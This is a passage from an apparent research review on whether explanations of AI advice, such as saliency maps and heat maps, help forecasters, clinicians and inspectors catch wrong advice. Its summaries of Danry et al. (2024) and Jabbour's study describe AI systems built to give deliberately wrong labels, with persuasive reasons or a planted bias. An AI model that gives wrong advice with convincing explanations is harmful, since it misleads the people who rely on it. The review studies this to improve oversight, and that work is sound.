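Forecasters can also prefer guidance that has no explanation. In 2021, Suman Ravuri and colleagues published a study in which 56 forecasters at Britain's Met Office compared three methods of predicting rain up to 90 minutes ahead. The forecasters ranked a generative neural network first for accuracy and usefulness in 89% of cases. They favoured it because its forecasts captured the extent and intensity of rain in realistic detail, whereas those of a competing neural network were blurred.

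Detail is valuable because a blurred forecast hides the intense cores that cause flash floods, but it helps only when it is in the right place. Suppose rain will fall at one of two neighbouring points. A blurred forecast gives each point 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. A sharp forecast gives one point 1 and the other 0, for an error of 0 if it picks the right point and 2 if it doesn't. By this measure, the sharp forecast is better on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time. The study showed what experts preferred, but it didn't test whether they would have issued better warnings or noticed when the realistic detail was wrong.

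Physical consistency is a stricter requirement than realistic appearance. An interviewee in *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) recalled a workshop at which forecasters met a researcher who worked on GraphCast, a global AI model from Google DeepMind. The forecasters said they couldn't use the model because it lacked physical consistency. The researcher offered to optimize it for any metrics they named. This is a second-hand account of one meeting, but it adds a request for physical consistency that did not come up in the interviews about storm hazards.

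Consistency means that the fields in a forecast fit together. Away from the surface and outside the tropics, for example, wind speed is roughly proportional to how steeply the pressure changes with distance. If pressure changes by 2 hectopascals over 100 km at 50 degrees latitude, the wind a kilometre or two up should be around 15 to 18 metres a second. A forecast of 30 there is suspect, even if the wind and pressure maps each look realistic. The inconsistency can also spread to models of air quality, rivers and oceans, which often take the forecast fields as inputs and treat them as consistent. Comparing the wind and pressure fields directly would reveal the mismatch, but a saliency map for the wind speed at that point would show only which inputs influenced it.

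### Requests and the displays that could meet them

Forecasters may ask for things that don't improve their forecasts. They made most of these requests away from the forecast desk, about products they had barely used, and they asked for what had served them well with physics-based models. Cains and colleagues recommend checking their findings against what forecasters do in real training and operations, since people don't always do what they say they will. Extra displays also take up attention. One forecaster described new products piling up on top of old ones, and in the 2022 trial some participants found that even a five-variable panel added to their information overload.

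The low demand for saliency maps is weak evidence for the same reason, since forecasters who have never used one may underestimate it. The requests are better evidence of what a saliency map would have to be combined with, because most are for information it doesn't contain. The table lists the main requests from the interviews, along with the one for physical consistency. Only the last is a direct request for what a saliency map provides, and it is the one Cains and colleagues leave out of their account of what forecasters valued most.

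| What forecasters want to know or do | Display that could help | Does a saliency map answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the guidance with observations | Radar and storm reports over the forecast | No |
| Know its failure modes | List of situations with the error rate in each | No, though developers may find some failures by studying many maps |
| Know how it verifies, alone and against other guidance | Scores for each product side by side | No |
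| Interact with the output | Viewer that steps through the forecast hour by hour | No, but a viewer could include one |
| See the inputs behind a particular output | Readout of input values for the chosen storm | Partly: it marks influential places but may not give the values |
| Know why the guidance works or fails | Training cases with known outcomes | Partly: it shows what influenced the model, not whether the model drew the right conclusion |
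| Know how developers trained it | Short training module | No |
| Examine past cases | Searchable archive, or similar cases of the kind that Kim and colleagues retrieve | No |
| Compare it with similar guidance and with its own earlier runs | Maps side by side and in sequence | No |
| Know whether today's weather is outside its experience | Warning when inputs are unlike the training data | No |
| Check that its fields are physically consistent | Comparison of related fields, such as wind and pressure | No |
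| Know which information it treated as most important | Ranking of variables, or a saliency map | Yes, if the map's fidelity is high |

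## Experiments outside weather on explained and unexplained advice

What forecasters say they want from an explanation doesn't show how explanations affect their decisions, and neither the Oklahoma trials nor the Korean prototype test measured that effect. Researchers in other fields have compared decisions made with explained and unexplained AI advice many times, usually with paid online participants. Many people conclude from this work that explanations make users accept AI advice more often, whether or not the advice is right.

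### The experiment behind the claim

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) provided the main evidence for this claim in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They had noticed that in nearly all earlier experiments reporting that explanations improved decisions, the AI was more accurate alone than when a person made the final decision with its help. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People could therefore have improved just by accepting the AI's advice more often.

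Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Each arm had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, most explanations were LIME highlights of the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, the explanation was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared.

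On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding the explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. But on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the averages.

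For the beer reviews, this means people accepted both right and wrong advice more often, because a reader who rejects one of two possible answers has to choose the other. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, average accuracy stays the same if acceptance rises by 2 percentage points for right advice and about 10 points for wrong advice. The law-school questions had four options, so someone could reject a wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.

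The experiment provides limited evidence about wrong advice because everyone judged the same 50 beer reviews, and the AI was wrong on only eight of them. With a hundred people per arm, it can measure responses to those eight mistakes precisely, but it can't show how people would respond to others. The significance tests that Bansal and colleagues describe compare overall accuracy, but the claim about acceptance depends on how people responded to right and wrong advice separately.

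On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw the AI's answer explained did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes could have taught them to be careful. In written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions.

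The researchers analysed comments from people who had seen explanations. Of these comments, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% mentioned that the highlights helped with skimming. Skimming is risky when a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, because highlights that support a "positive" verdict can lead the reader to stop before the complaint.

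To counter this, Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so people who became more suspicious of all 25 would have rejected a lot of correct advice.

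### Transparent models and empty reasons

Explanations might fail to expose mistakes because they describe the model badly. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each of its two or eight inputs by a fixed weight and added up the results. They saw either the weights, which describe the model completely, or only the price it gave.

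People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting what price it would give. Seeing the weights made no clear difference to how closely they followed the model's estimates when doing so would have helped, but it made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, so they relied more on bad advice. Because the estimates were prices, the researchers measured reliance by how far people moved away from the model's estimate rather than how often they accepted it.

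The mistakes involved apartments with odd layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms. Suppose a model adds $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It would price a 700-square-foot apartment with this layout at $1.6 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the model wrongly prices the third bathroom the same as the first, and a participant occupied with the weights may not think about that. The researchers suspected information overload, which some participants in the 2022 forecasting trial also reported.

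*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Malin Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations to thirty people. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw sentences that were worded as reasons but gave no information. Trust ratings were similar for the empty and the real explanations. With about ten people in each group, however, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of around 1.3 standard deviations. It also measured only trust, not whether people accepted the recommendations.

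The idea came from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% agreed when the reason was only that the person had to make copies, and 94% agreed when the person was in a rush. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when the person was in a rush. People apparently paid attention to the content of the reason when the request inconvenienced them more. By the same logic, a forecaster might accept an uninformative map for a minor decision but examine it before issuing a tornado warning.

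A more recent and much larger experiment found that explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements for truth on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw a sentence or two of reasons written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

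Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding wrong reasons raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, wrong labels lowered belief by 1.72 points and wrong reasons lowered it by another 0.72. People who said they knew more about a topic were no less misled. If anything, explanations for wrong labels increased their belief in false headlines more. Reasons that did not logically support the label were less convincing for false headlines, so readers paid some attention to content.

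Danry and colleagues measured beliefs rather than decisions, and the explanations in their experiment contained new factual claims that readers couldn't easily check. A saliency map contains no such claims, but a forecaster who sees a bright patch over a storm's core may supply their own reasons for it, as the Korean experts did when they interpreted highlighted mountains as a sign of converging air.

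### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it seems to take more effort than it's worth, not just because an explanation is present. In five online studies, a total of 731 participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a path from the start to the exit, and the path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

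The main study had 340 participants, half with explanations and half without. On mazes 10 or 25 squares across, explanations made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On mazes 50 squares across, people with explanations accepted wrong suggestions less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a model estimate of 1.74 for this reduction. If that figure is in log odds, as the size of some of their other estimates suggests, acceptance of wrong suggestions would fall from 50% to about 15%.

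They do not report how often people accepted correct advice, but accuracy on the large mazes also rose with explanations. General suspicion of the AI is therefore an unlikely cause, because the AI was usually right and people who rejected its suggestions indiscriminately would have made more mistakes.

The other studies varied how much effort the task took and how much it paid. When the explanation was a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, participants were willing to give up more pay for explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

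However, the result depends on the task. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had planned two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages while the AI highlighted the text that contained its answer. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think the passages, even at five paragraphs, were too easy to skim for the highlights to save much effort. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after the fact. They also chose the maze task after the Wikipedia task had failed to show a large effect.

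They explain the results of Bansal and colleagues similarly. The reviews were easy to judge without an explanation, and the arguments for the law-school answers were hard to check, so the explanations did not make checking much easier than doing the task in either case.

### The decision whether to check

For example, a forecaster who has just received guidance for a storm can accept it or check it. Accepting it takes no effort, but the guidance may be wrong. Checking it takes time and is worthwhile only if the expected gain outweighs that time. The expected gain is the chance that the guidance is wrong, times the chance that a check would reveal the error, times the value of avoiding the mistake.

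Suppose the guidance is wrong 20% of the time and the forecaster would spend up to ten minutes to avoid a wrong decision. A full analysis of the storm catches 90% of errors, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10, or 1.8 minutes. This is less than the four minutes the analysis takes, so the forecaster accepts the guidance unchecked. An explanation that reveals 60% of errors has an expected gain of 1.2 minutes and takes only half a minute, so it is worth using. The table shows how the choice changes with the explanation and the circumstances.

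| Check | Cost (minutes) | Expected gain (minutes) | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full analysis, catches 90% of errors | 4 | 1.8 | No |
| Clear explanation, catches 60% | 0.5 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Same explanation in a form that takes longer to read | 2 | 1.2 | No |
| Map that looks plausible for most errors, catches 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Clear explanation on a busy shift, when each minute costs three times as much | 1.5 | 1.2 | No |
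| Clear explanation for guidance that is wrong only 5% of the time | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out cases where a check might lead the forecaster to reject correct guidance. But it shows why time pressure matters. A forecaster handling several storms may stop using an explanation that works well on a quiet day, and the Korean forecasters expected to make little use of displays that took effort to read. Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. If avoiding a missed tornado justifies an hour of work instead of ten minutes, even the full analysis is worth doing, provided the forecaster has the four minutes it takes.

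As guidance improves and errors become rarer, forecasters can expect to gain less from each check, so they may stop looking at explanations just as the remaining errors become harder to anticipate.

Under this account, people should ignore an unhelpful explanation, but Bansal and colleagues found that explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice. Something else must have made the advice more persuasive in their experiment, perhaps the impression that an AI that gives reasons is competent. The lists of moves in the maze studies had no such effect. Both mechanisms could operate, since people who decide not to check an explanation can still find it reassuring to have one.

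Designers can also make it harder to accept advice immediately. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which participants accepted wrong advice less often under measures such as a forced wait before the explanation appeared. Participants also accepted right advice less often, and they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A forced wait would also be hard to justify on a warning shift.

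### What an explanation lets a person verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) take a stricter view in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An accurate, easily understood description of how the AI reached the answer isn't enough. The maze path is the ideal case because anyone who follows it without meeting a wall has proved that the exit is right. The apartment weights explained the model completely but didn't let people verify the price.

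Fok and Weld add that in most decision tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify. Weather forecasting is a clear example, since nobody can confirm at 4 pm that hail will fall at 5 pm. A forecaster can verify only part of the basis for the prediction. If a saliency map shows that a high hail probability depends on one patch of strong radar echoes, the forecaster can check a second radar to see whether the patch is real.

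Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlights on image patches, unlike the maze paths in their study, give incomplete information about how a model behaves. They leave to future research whether their results extend to such highlights.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. If guidance has a good record and nothing on the screen suggests a problem, accepting it is a sensible strategy even when the guidance turns out to be wrong.

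From 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded teams to develop and test explanation methods. In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, David Gunning and colleagues (2021) report that users preferred systems with explanations, but that the mental effort of interpreting them could reduce performance. They also report that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, which is close to what Vasconcelos and colleagues later found with mazes.

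The retrospective also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, which counts against the idea that they always persuade. But it is weaker evidence on this point than the individual experiments, because it summarizes many teams' work in brief lessons and does not give acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

### Averages over many experiments

Max Schemmer and colleagues statistically combined the results of earlier experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis. People who received AI advice with explanations performed better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations. The benefit over working alone could therefore have come from the advice rather than the explanations.

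*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), covers 106 experiments with 370 results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

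Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that included explanations and those that did not. This comparison is less direct than a trial that randomly assigns explanations, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier meta-analysis.

In a newer meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. So explanations seem to improve people's attitudes more consistently than their performance. But none of these averages separates acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice, so opposite effects on accuracy, like those for the beer reviews, could offset each other.

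### Recent experiments on changing one's mind

The 2025 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, in which most participants overlooked an instruction hidden in an explanation, compared AI advice with and without explanations. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. One group saw no explanation. The others saw feature attributions, which show how much each fact about the student influenced the AI, as highlighting on the data table, a bar chart or text.

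When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Highlighting did not significantly change how often they switched, but bar charts and text explanations made them switch more often. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, which would raise a 36% chance of switching to 79%. Spillner and colleagues describe people with these explanations as 6.5 times as likely to switch, but the probability in this example only slightly more than doubles. The table shows the switching rates for some of the groups.

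| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14 |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6 |

People without AI experience who read text explanations could hardly tell right advice from wrong, but they may still have made better decisions than average because they followed the AI more often. The overall switching rates imply that the AI was right in about 64% of disagreements. If the same share applies to this group, they ended up right in about 59% of disagreements, compared with 55% for all participants.

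These comparisons are exploratory, and some of the groups were small. Spillner and colleagues also ran the text and bar-chart conditions in a later round, with a different model of the same accuracy, so the format may not account for the whole difference. The results still suggest that a persuasive format can matter as much as the explanation's content.

Participants also spent little time on the explanations. In 45% of cases they took less than five seconds, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This would be reasonable for forecasters, because an explanation can change their decision mainly when the guidance disagrees with them. But they would then barely examine the errors they share with the guidance.

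Advice can mislead people even when it comes without an explanation. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to make decisions about meals for managing diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion before receiving any explanation. They switched to a wrong answer in 46% of the cases where their first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and to the right answer in 42% of the cases where their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

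The study with the participants most like forecasters took place at a German hospital. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan. Of the 16 participants, 12 were ward managers or their deputies, who regularly plan shifts, and four were nurses. Each person considered six suggestions without explanations and six with explanations a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

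Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence barely changed. But eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, the median share of time spent looking at the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions and explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the schedule by eye.

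That could be a benefit or a danger. An explanation that points planners to the relevant shifts can help them check a suggestion more quickly, but if they read it instead of checking, they may miss a conflict that is visible only in the schedule. The equivalent for forecasters would be looking at the saliency map instead of the radar. Rollwagen and colleagues do not separate acceptance of good suggestions from acceptance of bad ones, so the result fits either interpretation. With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

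### How far the claim extends

Explanations do not always raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice. They reduced overreliance in large mazes, helped when the AI misjudged book reviews, and made no significant difference to the nurse planners' overall acceptance. In the hotel-review experiment that Schemmer and colleagues published in 2023, highlighted words increased acceptance of right advice but did not significantly increase acceptance of wrong advice. Even in the main source of the claim, the pattern appeared in only two of three tasks.

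The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that explanations seldom help people reject wrong advice unless they make the error easy to see. The experiments on beer reviews, apartment prices and student predictions all fit this claim. So do the exceptions, since a path through a wall is visibly wrong and the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most readers. The claim is less certain for experts, because most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task, while forecasters have years of experience and other sources to check the guidance against.

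That experience could make a saliency map more useful or less. A forecaster may recognize a radar artefact that a novice would miss, so a map that highlights it could expose an error with little effort. But experienced forecasters may also find the radar as easy to read as the map, like people solving a small maze. When an error leaves the highlighted area looking normal, the map gives forecasters nothing to check. In those cases, the experiments give little reason to expect fewer mistakes and some reason to expect more confidence in the wrong forecast.

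## Heat maps shown to doctors, inspectors and other image readers

A saliency map over a radar image is much closer to the heat maps shown to doctors and factory workers than to highlighted words or a bar chart. On a chest X-ray, the heat map colours the parts that influenced a model's diagnosis, and on a circuit board it marks a suspected fault. The two main studies with such readers seem to conflict. In a 2023 study, heat maps did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model, but in a 2024 study, both factory workers and radiologists made better decisions with heat maps than without.

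### A biased model with its bias on display

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the clinicians' experiment in the medical journal *JAMA*. They asked 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely patients with acute respiratory failure were to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Like forecasters, the participants had evidence besides the AI, including symptoms, laboratory results and the X-ray itself. According to The Hospitalist, each person saw two cases without AI, six with it and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 people to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

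Three of the six AI cases used predictions from a deliberately biased model, as Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports. One model rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over, and another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients. The researchers expected the heat maps to reveal these biases. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example from the pneumonia model, which the team had actually trained to predict age. The map highlights the patient's bones, where low density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs.

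The accuracy figures below come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Clinicians who recognized the bias every time and ignored the model would have returned to about 73% accuracy, so the maps provided roughly a fifth of the possible benefit. Most of the harm came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, and The Hospitalist reports that explanations did little to reduce it.

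The maps failed to expose an error that the researchers considered obvious, but they also don't seem to have made the biased predictions more persuasive. If they had, accuracy should have fallen below 61.7%, but it rose slightly.

One possible reason for the failure is that two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't expect such bias may mistake a highlighted collar bone for a quirk of the display. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also suggested that clinicians may need more training with such explanations, and that images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing. *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (2023), an observational study of 13 radiologists and trainees, found that AI explanations of chest X-rays present visual evidence differently from how radiologists explain findings to one another. A heat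 map shows a location, and the reader has to work out what is there and why it matters.

### Circuit boards and lung lesions

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the more favourable results. In the first of its two experiments, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, in at most 35 minutes. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. A randomly assigned control group got only the score, while the other workers also got a heat map of suspected defects.

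In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. They too were shown a score, with or without a heat map. The table gives the results for both groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards (or X-rays with lesions) and the share of faultless boards (or X-rays without lesions) that people identified correctly.

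| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heat maps, the factory workers followed the model's correct predictions more often and overruled its wrong ones more often, without taking longer. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73.1% of the workers with heat maps did better.

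However, the evidence about wrong predictions comes from very few boards. The model caught 26 of the 28 defects (92.9%), and its balanced accuracy implies that it passed 169 of the 172 faultless boards, so it was wrong on only five. On average, a worker with only the score accepted about 0.7 of these wrong predictions, and a worker with the heat map accepted about 0.2. The difference was much larger for right predictions, where the average worker mistakenly overruled about 13 without the map and about 3 with it.

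Among the radiologists, the heat maps seem mostly to have increased acceptance. By the same arithmetic, their model was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays: it missed two of the seven lesion cases and raised three false alarms. Radiologists who saw the maps followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues had expected them to follow wrong predictions less often. They report no significance test for the difference on wrong predictions, and with only five of these it could be chance.

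Counting all 50 X-rays equally, the radiologists were right on about 71% with the score alone and 79% with the heat map. The heat map also made them follow the model's predictions, right or wrong, about 9.4 percentage points more often. With a model that is right 90% of the time, following it indiscriminately that much more often would raise accuracy by 9.4 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 7.5 points. Indiscriminate acceptance could therefore explain nearly all of the 8-point gain.

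The radiologists were still useful as a check on the model. If they had always followed it, they would have been right on 90% of the X-rays but missed two of the seven lesion cases. They found about 90% of the lesion cases with or without the map, but they also raised more false alarms. The map reduced those false alarms, which is a benefit even if it happened because the radiologists accepted the model's advice more often.

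### What could reconcile the results

Senoner and colleagues suggest that Jabbour's clinicians gained only 1.5 points from explanations of the standard model because they also saw the biased one, which may have lowered their trust in the AI. This may be part of the reason, but the clinicians lost 11 points by following the biased model, so they are unlikely to have become very suspicious of the AI.

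A more important difference is that the factory workers could check the highlighted area for a fault themselves. The heat maps marked places where a board deviated from a faultless one. If a map highlighted an empty socket, the worker could compare that spot with the reference picture and see that a component was missing. Fok and Weld consider being able to verify the answer in this way necessary for an explanation to improve decisions.

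Jabbour's maps required more interpretation. A clinician had to notice that the colours lay outside the lungs, conclude that the model had no good basis for its prediction, and then diagnose the patient without the model's help. The highlighted bones did not show whether the patient had pneumonia. An 80-year-old may well have it, so even a clinician who found the map odd could find the prediction plausible.

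The factory maps were arguably more detailed predictions, not explanations in the usual sense. A score of 60 means that a board probably has a defect, and the map shows where the defect probably is. Workers who received only the score had to search the whole board, with about ten seconds per picture. They may also have found the scale awkward, since a board scoring 85 out of 100 counted as suspect. Neither experiment tested a plain box around the suspected defect or an uninformative map, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from showing what had influenced the model.

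Another result suggests that the maps helped mainly by showing people where to look. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained workers recruited online. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 for the factory workers. The untrained workers should have gained much less if the maps had worked mainly by letting experts check the model's reasons against their own knowledge.

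The models also made different kinds of errors. The factory model made a few isolated mistakes, some of which workers may have noticed as soon as they looked at the highlighted spot. The biased hospital models made the same kind of mistake for a whole class of patients, and for a reason that made some medical sense. Developers of weather models have to worry about both kinds. An error caused by a faulty radar reading resembles the factory model's mistakes, while always overestimating hail in humid air resembles the biased diagnoses.

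The studies also differed in whether the model was better than the people using it. In the experiments by Senoner and colleagues, the factory model did better than workers who had only its score, and the radiology model was right more often than the radiologists, so following either model more closely tended to help. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so they can't show how well the workers and radiologists would have done alone. Jabbour's biased model was worse than unaided clinicians, so clinicians using it could avoid harm only by recognizing when to ignore it.

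### When a good-looking map accompanies a wrong answer

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether it matters how good an explanation looks. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained in chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three experienced radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. This rating does not measure fidelity, because a map can mark a medically relevant place without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

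Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but explanations had opposite effects depending on whether their quality matched the quality of the advice. A poor explanation can reveal that advice is wrong, and a good one can support advice that is correct. Saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9% compared with no explanation when the two didn't match, either because a poor map cast doubt on correct advice or because a medically sensible map supported wrong advice.

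The second mismatch resembles the earlier example of a false hail alarm with a bright patch over the storm's core. The first could also be common in weather forecasting, because a model may reach a correct forecast using a pattern that forecasters don't recognize.

Jabbour's maps should have been ideal for revealing mistakes, since they were visibly wrong and accompanied wrong predictions. Kayser and colleagues may have encouraged participants to look more critically by asking them, after each explained case, how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right. They included this question partly to make participants engage with the explanation. Nothing on an ordinary shift would prompt a forecaster to assess the explanation for every storm.

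The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They liked written explanations best and saliency maps least, ranking the maps slightly below no explanation. They also thought the model with saliency maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. But when the advice was wrong, people were 6.2% less accurate with written explanations than with saliency maps, apparently because the fluent medical prose made wrong advice more convincing.

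Combining text with a map reduced this overreliance and gave the best results when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Decisions took an average of 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with both map and text. Forecasters could spare a few extra seconds for many decisions, but these readers had only one map over one picture to examine.

An explanation can also help readers catch one kind of error but not another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with readers of scans that show how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation helped them find local errors because they could check the marked lesion, but it did not help them evaluate how the AI had turned its findings into a cancer stage. Similarly, a forecaster could use a saliency map to check that a strong echo is a real storm but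 still not know whether the model was right to predict hail from it.

Agreement between the AI's reasons and the reader's own seems to affect trust only slightly. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.087 between clinicians' trust and the overlap in reasons, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The calculation included only images on which the clinician and the AI had made the same diagnosis. The pattern could differ when they disagree, which is when trust would matter most for the final decision.

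Even specialists may gain little from a saliency map once they have the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map. The increase from adding the map was not significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so they may already have settled on an answer before seeing the map. A forecaster who receives the probability first and opens the explanation later might also have decided by then.

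### Boxes, typical cases and first impressions

Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation by asking 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to diagnose eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the areas said to have influenced the diagnosis. Others saw global explanations, which showed the X-ray beside a typical example of the diagnosed condition. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds, so the experiment tested how people respond to explanations, not whether software can produce faithful ones.

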